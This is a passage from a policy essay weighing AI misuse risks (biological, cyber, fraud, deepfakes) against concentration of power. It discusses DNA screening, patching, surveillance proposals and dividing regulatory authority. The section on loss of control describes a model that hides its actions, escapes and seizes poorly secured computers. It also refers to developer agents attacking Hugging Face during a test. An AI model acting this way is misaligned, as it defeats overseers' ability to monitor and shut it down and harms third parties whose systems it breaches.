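Their argument about biology is less convincing. They write that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work when the terrorist uses AI. The same controls would apply, but AI might lead to many more attempts. If the controls stop 90 per cent of attempts and ten times as many people try, ten times as many will succeed. The controls would have to stop 99 per cent to keep the number of successes the same.

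In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to cooperate and spend money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions also place the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying. The order against Anthropic's models, issued a month after the essay, fits this explanation because it took only one letter, while protecting every hospital from the same kind of model would take years of funding.

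### Screening DNA orders

A person who has designed a germ on a computer still needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders check whether the sequence resembles part of a known dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use. Screening works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with the help of a hosted model, an open one or a textbook.

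In the United States, screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary until the government issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford called the policy real progress but doubted that NIST, the standards agency that has to implement it, would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but noted that it doesn't cover anyone without federal funding. He hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everybody.

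NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can extend screening beyond federal grantees. A bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require screening of all gene synthesis, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Suppliers would undergo audits and face fines of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text, published by the U.S. Senate as *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a short-term stopgap while the government develops a broader system.

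Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to also lead some foreign suppliers to adopt screening so that they can keep selling to American laboratories. This approach could work faster than a treaty, but it gives no incentive to suppliers without American customers.

Tests show that screening can fail. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an experiment in which Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and existing software didn't reliably recognise the results. They warned the software's developers privately, and updated versions did much better. In another test, researchers bought pieces of controlled agents from several suppliers, none of which could see the others' orders. The Senate bill would require a way to detect such split orders without exposing customers' research.

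Even if suppliers meet ambitious screening targets, some dangerous orders will get through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order about 72 per cent of the time. Someone who could try three suppliers without consequences would get the order past at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time. Suppliers therefore need to report suspicious orders to the police and to each other.

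Benchtop DNA synthesizers weaken the chokepoint, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't order it from a supplier. The American policy covers new machines and encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy back old ones. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. A supplier could look for the mark to help trace honest work, but an attacker could use a design tool that doesn't add one.

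Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that medicine alone can't keep pace with a new germ. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. The G7 governments have since endorsed a target of 100 days. If infections doubled every week, they would still grow about 20,000-fold in that time. If masks and clean air slowed the doubling time to two weeks, infections would grow only about 140-fold. These measures work against many germs, so governments can prepare them before they know what an attacker will make.

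Suppliers pay for screening and can pass the cost on to their customers, while universities' biosafety officers take on much of the extra work. Masks and spare vaccine factories are harder to finance. A company can't earn much from equipment that sits unused for twenty years, so taxpayers will have to pay for most of it.

### Finding flaws and installing patches

Defenders have better prospects in computer security, because a program's owner can use the same AI as an attacker to find flaws, and can also read all the code and change it. But experts disagree about who gains more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

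The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term but may favour defenders later. AI speeds up most of an attacker's work, including finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Defenders have to test repairs, coordinate several departments and keep services running, and AI speeds up that work much less.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A defender mostly needs to find flaws, while an attacker also needs to exploit them, so a model that was good only at finding them would favour defence. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both skills.

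Selected defenders got early access to Mythos on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*, and Willison noted a week later that the UK's AI Security Institute had found it comparable to Mythos at discovering vulnerabilities. The defenders had therefore had exclusive use of that ability for 16 days. OpenAI could still refuse attackers' requests and close their accounts, so defenders had a longer head start over people using open models. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese open model of mid-July, performed well below the newest frontier models in a joint British and American test of cyberattack skills. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November.

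On 11 May, Google reported that someone had already exploited a previously unknown flaw using code that Google believed AI had helped develop.

A few months is long enough to find many flaws but often too short to repair them everywhere. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*, OpenAI now considers installing patches more pressing than discovering flaws, because AI finds more flaws than defenders can handle. Suppose a software company takes 20 days to write a patch and a hospital takes 60 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing time to two days, the hospital is still exposed for 62 days, down from 80. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for a while, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

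Organizations left known software flaws unfixed even before attackers had AI to help exploit them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited two months later. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, all of which could have protected themselves with measures that were already known.

Defenders can probably fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them in a web browser that updates itself on a billion computers within days. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that frequently updated software is more resilient. But defenders probably can't yet keep ahead of attackers at a water company with 20-year-old control software. The company can gain more by disconnecting the controls from the internet or keeping a manual backup, since neither depends on finding every flaw first.

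The organisations most in need of protection often have the least money. Participants in a discussion recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) pointed out that a company bears the full cost of better security, while many others share the benefit. For example, a hospital that blocks an intruder also protects its suppliers, who don't contribute to the cost. The participants suggested liability, insurance, government purchasing standards and shared public funding as remedies.

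AI companies pay for some of the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that helps repair widely used software, and OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits. The credits also attract customers, and a school can't use them to pay someone to install a patch at the weekend. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI opposes limiting these tools to a small group of approved partners, though OpenAI gains from selling more of them.

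### Stopping payments and removing images

People's susceptibility to deception is harder to fix than flaws in software. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion expected AI to strengthen defences against flaws in code, but also to make impersonation and deceptive messages more effective. A bank, however, can look for signs of fraud in the payment itself, without judging whether a message was genuine. In a romance scam, for example, the bank still sees a pensioner sending her savings to an account opened last week, however convincing the AI-written messages were. Better models don't change that pattern much, so controls on payments should remain useful as AI improves.

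Britain has given banks a strong reason to look for patterns that suggest a scam. Since October 2024, they have had to repay most customers who are tricked into transferring money to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to close scammers' accounts. Banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days while they investigate, which may infuriate an honest customer who is buying a house. The repayment rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, so scammers can switch to those.

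Messaging services and social networks could stop scams earlier than banks can, but they have less reason to. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. If a platform earns money from a scam advertisement and a bank repays the victim, the platform gains little by removing the advertisement. Australia passed a law in 2025 that can impose duties on platforms and phone companies as well as banks, which spreads the cost more fairly.

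A sexual deepfake usually involves no payment that could be stopped, and the harm grows as people share the image. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the criminal penalty helps to avoid the harm and the removal rule is a remedy.

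A remedy that starts after two days is slow for a teenager whose classmates all see the picture within hours. The victim also has to find the image and report it, and the remedy mostly doesn't reach private messages. The British service StopNCII helps stop copies by letting an adult create a fingerprint of an image on their own phone, which participating platforms use to block matching uploads without receiving the original. But someone with an image generator can make a new picture whose fingerprint doesn't match.

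Civil liberties groups object that the 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete material before checking the complaint, and that people could use false complaints to remove lawful material. A penalty for knowingly false complaints and a quick appeal would reduce this danger without leaving abusive material up longer.

Platforms can do more when they also run the image generator. In January 2026 X restricted its chatbot Grok after users had made it produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. X should have done this earlier, and the restriction had no effect on models people had already downloaded. Defences are unlikely to outpace the creation of deepfakes, but they can keep many of them from reaching an audience. Victims still bear most of the harm even when platforms pay for the removals.

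The case for laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to these laws. People who strongly disagree about licensing frontier models could support the same law requiring the removal of deepfakes.

### When a developer loses control

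Much of this preparation depends on a delay between the first model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. If a developer loses control of its newest model, there is no delay, and outside defenders have nothing equally capable to use against it. Toner points out that people have long experience of adapting to bad actors' use of new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

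Chokepoints outside AI are suited to stopping human criminals, who need things such as money or DNA. An escaped model might need only computing power, which it could take from poorly secured computers. Trial and error may not work either. A bank that misses one kind of scam can change its rules the next month, but Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep control of AI that rapidly improves itself.

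*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies its framework to a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more important decisions to AI. Governments could limit automation in risky fields, require human approval and audits, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions. These measures depend on people still being able to see what the system is doing and switch it off. A developer can no longer do this if its model hides its actions and escapes.

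General protection still helps because repairing a flaw stops both criminals and escaped agents from using it. Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented the July attack, whoever was behind it. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect many defences against misaligned AI to lie outside the model. That is reasonable for agents like those in July, which Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, but less convincing for a model that finds flaws far faster than any defender can repair them.

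The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* warns that resilience should not excuse risks that someone could have prevented at the source. Developers can often prevent them there. OpenAI took its frontier training off the live internet within months of the attack, while securing every computer its models might have reached would take many years and the cooperation of people outside the company.

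## When protection against one risk increases the other

OpenAI could take its frontier training off the live internet because it controlled the machines. Stopping misuse by individuals at the source would mean controlling what millions of people do with their own computers, and somebody would have to hold that power. Reducing a developer's power can also make misuse easier. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up much of its control over users, but makes the model available to anyone who wants to do harm.

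### The dilemma

For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, there is an argument that no safe choice exists:

1. If a great many people can cause a catastrophe, somebody probably will.
2. Preventing this requires either watching nearly everyone or keeping the capability in a few hands.
3. Whoever does the watching, or keeps the capability, gains power that nobody can check.

If all of this is true, a society has to accept either a probable catastrophe or unchecked power. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary fraud, because a society can survive many frauds and can reduce them without watching everyone.

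The argument concerns what would happen if AI made it easy to cause mass death. If a million people could do it, someone probably would sooner or later, even if hardly anyone wanted to. AI may not make it easy, and the laboratory trial from mid-2025 gives some support for that, at least for beginners.

The claim that only surveillance or exclusive control can prevent a catastrophe is weaker, because it leaves out protective measures such as DNA screening and clean indoor air. A DNA supplier has to check only its own customers. But these measures work only if there is a chokepoint, such as a DNA supplier, or enough time to prepare, and some future technology might offer neither.

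Exclusive control may also lead to surveillance. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so regulators would have to monitor data centres, which would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" as training got cheaper. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, adds that people could link their gaming computers over the internet to train a model together. A government that began by supervising a few companies might therefore end up monitoring computers in people's homes.

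Power over others does not always go unchecked, either. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the IRS, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Democracies depend on many such refusals, along with courts and elections. But if AI had been choosing whom to audit, there might have been nobody to refuse. AI could make a coup easier for the same reason. Whether power goes unchecked therefore depends on how people design the institutions that hold it.

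### Bostrom's preventive policing

Bostrom considers an extreme form of surveillance that he calls preventive policing, in which a state would watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and send anything suspicious to an official, who could question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. People could remove the tag only in places with their own sensors. He estimates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and that lower crime might save more than that.

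If one person anywhere could release a germ that killed billions, a single country without such policing would endanger all the others. Bostrom's argument therefore also supports global governance strong enough to make every state comply, including one that refused because its constitution protects privacy. This governance could come from an international body or from one superpower that imposed its will on the rest.

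Bostrom thinks any general protection against easy mass destruction would need mass surveillance. This is easy to mistake for a recommendation, but he doesn't claim that a technology making such destruction easy will appear, and he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. That reading is slightly too narrow, since his claim covers any means of easy mass destruction.

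He lists several dangers himself. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life. People who knew that everything was being recorded might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

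Waiting to build the system until the danger is obvious would avoid these harms, but Bostrom doubts that it would work, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, though that would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", which whoever next controlled the system could switch on. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but governments could also panic after building the careful system.

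Some critics focus on who would be in charge. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects the freedom tag in *d/acc* (2025) because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. His example is Covid, which government-funded research may have caused and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. The first claim remains disputed, but the second is well documented. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin suggests imagining that a dice roll decides which major government takes over the world. People who trust their own government may find a takeover less attractive if the winner could be Russia or China.

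The journalist Kelsey Piper made a different objection in Vox in 2018. She argued that perfect surveillance would make bad laws easier to enforce along with good ones. Police could still enforce the law selectively, and legislators could still ban things that people ought to be free to do.

The system would also miss some plotters. If one person in a million among 8 billion were plotting an attack, there would be 8,000 plotters, and a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 80. Civilisation might survive if each of those 80 could destroy a city, but the system would have failed if each could destroy civilisation. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching everyone, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. Building a weapon takes time, so the tags would get several chances to detect each plotter, but such accuracy is still hard to imagine.

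A system for catching plotters would also lock up innocent people by mistake. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

### Spreading power instead

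The opposite remedy is to give many people capable AI, so that nobody can dominate the rest. Buterin calls one version d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and preferring those that don't give central authorities more power. Small communities can stay free when defence is easy, but Buterin expects easy attack to lead to a period of war followed by rule by the strongest.

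Buterin accepts that spreading power isn't enough. If attackers have the advantage, a decentralised world faces constant danger of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control by offering protection. Supporters of open AI often don't address this problem.

Buterin proposes to deal with rare attackers by making their attacks fail. In a story set in 2042, a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid appears in a city with good ventilation and air filters. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and hospitals can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months without compulsory measures.

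The story depends heavily on the air filters. Suppose that people who follow the advice infect nobody and everyone else behaves as before. If 60 per cent comply, the outbreak shrinks only if each infected person would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 others on average. A very contagious virus would exceed that limit unless the filters had already stopped most infections. Buterin's plan is therefore plausible for a society that has spent years improving its buildings, but would help much less in one that hasn't.

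AI safety researchers have pressed Buterin on this delay, since powerful AI may arrive long before the defences do. He responds by proposing liability for harm. It would fall first on users, because they decide what an AI does, and also on the companies that deploy and develop it, because many users couldn't pay. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack. That would encourage better security everywhere, but it would also punish a poor hospital whose computers an AI had hijacked, and liability of any kind wouldn't deter an attacker who is ready to die.

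Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in reply to Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 case for regulating frontier models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so the only way to guarantee safety is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service. But if AI becomes enormously powerful, the few people with the full model will have a huge advantage over everyone else. Howard predicts that companies and governments will then train their own, criminals will steal copies, and ambitious people will seek jobs at the developers or on the licensing board, leaving ordinary people as almost the only ones without access to a full model.

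Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He argues that most people are not malicious, and that millions of well-meaning people with the best AI would find and counter threats better than a few companies could. If someone can use AI to work out how to misuse a DNA printer, others can use it to learn that the printer needs protection. Securing every DNA printer would be a big job, he thinks, but smaller and less invasive than controlling every computer.

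That last comparison is persuasive where the dangerous equipment is easy to identify. The appeal to the well-meaning majority is less persuasive, because honest biologists can't recall a virus once someone has released it, however many of them there are, and the owner of a machine may not replace it even after learning that it's dangerous. Howard also thought society had time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate looks very hard to defend after three years of much faster progress.

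The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cause harm only when people use them. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before the company had released the most capable of them. One could call the test a use, but a rule about use would then have to cover much of development.

A balance between many powerful AI systems might not last either. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that if every system grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. If growth speeds up as a system becomes more capable, a small lead widens. Suppose a system's ability x grows at a rate equal to its square:

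dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

If one system starts with a capability of 1.1 and another with 1, the leader is 10 per cent ahead. Its lead grows to 83 per cent by t = 0.8, and by t = 0.9 it is 11 times as capable as the other. Real growth would run into limits such as the supply of chips, and nobody knows whether AI will follow a curve like this. But if it does, giving everyone AI at the start won't keep power evenly spread.

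### How experts compare the two risks

If one of these risks were clearly greater, a government might reasonably accept more of the other. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

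For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. However, everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list.

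| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Centralisation of power |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts naming it a top-three concern | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks came out slightly ahead on every measure, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap so much that the result is close to a tie. The two were also the experts' most common top concerns.

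Neither category exactly matches the risks discussed here. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes a state building autonomous weapons as well as a lone attacker with a chatbot, and centralisation of power includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The scale also put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

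These probabilities may be too high. Some participants had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give higher chances of extreme events than people with good forecasting records. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. The comparison between the two risks is probably more reliable than either number, since much of the bias should affect both.

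The study's experts weren't asked whether measures against one risk would worsen the other. They expected practical precautions to reduce both, but each expert may have had different precautions in mind. They also gave developers and governments the most responsibility for addressing nearly every risk. Developers and governments are also the best placed to abuse concentrated power, so supervising them would become more important if the experts' advice were followed.

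### Dividing the power to restrict

A government can reduce the danger from any one authority by dividing that authority's powers. An agency that both licensed AI developers and investigated their users could threaten to revoke a company's licence unless it handed over a journalist's conversations. If one body issued licences and another investigated users, and investigators needed a judge's approval to see private messages, an official in either body would need help from outside it to get the conversations this way.

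Investigators who are kept separate from other agencies may not learn what those agencies know. In March 2000 the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a future September 11 hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI didn't start looking for him until late August 2001. A licensing body that found a serious weakness in a model would need a quick way to warn investigators without giving them everything in its files.

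The monitors also need oversight. Since 1978 a special American court has reviewed requests for national security surveillance. It approved almost 34,000 between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11. Those figures make it look more compliant than it was, because officials often changed or withdrew requests when the court raised doubts. But the court relied on what the FBI told it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. An AI overseer would need direct access to the logs, for the same reason that outside researchers needed more freedom to study the July attack.

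Simple controls can greatly reduce how often staff search people's data. FBI employees searched for Americans in one foreign intelligence database nearly 3 million times in the year to November 2021, and about 57,000 times in the year to November 2023. Between those years, the FBI began requiring staff to opt in to searching that database and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. One hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure, but the fall was large even without it. An AI company could place similar controls on employees who read users' conversations.

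Restrictions on AI capabilities lose much of their value once an open model with the same capabilities appears, so time limits suit them. A restriction could lapse after a year unless the government published evidence that it still worked. Surveillance powers need expiry dates even more, because they stay useful to whoever holds them after the original danger has passed.

An expiry date on a government power may achieve little if nobody knows how officials are using it. Congress repeatedly renewed the law under which the National Security Agency was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. An official oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. When the law next expired, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

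Having several gatekeepers can protect people from a biased or corrupt one, but the effect depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose each gatekeeper approves 5 per cent of dangerous applicants and refuses 10 per cent of honest ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous applicants approved | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper decides | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 14% | 0.1% |
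| All three must approve | 0.01% | 27% |

Letting any one of three approvers allow a request makes sense for ordinary AI services, where a wrongful refusal is the main worry. Requiring all three to approve would be better for requests for help with dangerous viruses. *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* proposes dividing AI into separate services for subjects such as virology and rocketry, which would make it easier to apply different rules to each. But general-purpose models already combine these subjects.

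Banking shows what can go wrong when gatekeepers compete for customers. American lenders could choose between federal regulators funded by fees from the firms they supervised. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide had to sell itself to avoid collapse, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. AI gatekeepers should therefore not depend on fees from the companies that choose them, and they would need a common minimum standard.

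Buterin applies joint approval to hardware. If liability proved too weak, industrial AI chips could contain a component that stopped them unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an approval every week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's machines and spare another's.

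This design limits favouritism unusually well, but it gives each body a veto over the whole industry. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 3 per cent per year. The scheme deliberately excludes consumer hardware, so it would do little about someone misusing a downloaded model at home and is better suited to preventing a developer from losing control of its AI.

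Public rules for refusing service would protect users from the companies that decide who gets access. Banks have had to decide whom to refuse for longer than AI companies have. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for serving a money launderer, but the bank usually loses little by dropping an honest customer, so it has reason to drop anyone who looks risky and to report too many transactions as suspicious. Europol found in 2017 that authorities in the European Union followed up only about 10 per cent of such reports. A law that fined AI companies only for missing dangerous users would give them the same incentives.

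In November 2022 the British bank Coutts decided to close the account of the politician Nigel Farage. Internal papers that Farage made public in 2023 cited his political views among other considerations. Britain has since passed rules requiring banks to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions for suspected crime. AI companies could follow a similar rule for ordinary bans, but they would have to cut off a suspected attacker at once and might need to keep the reason secret. An outside body could hear appeals in those cases and see the evidence the company withheld from the user.
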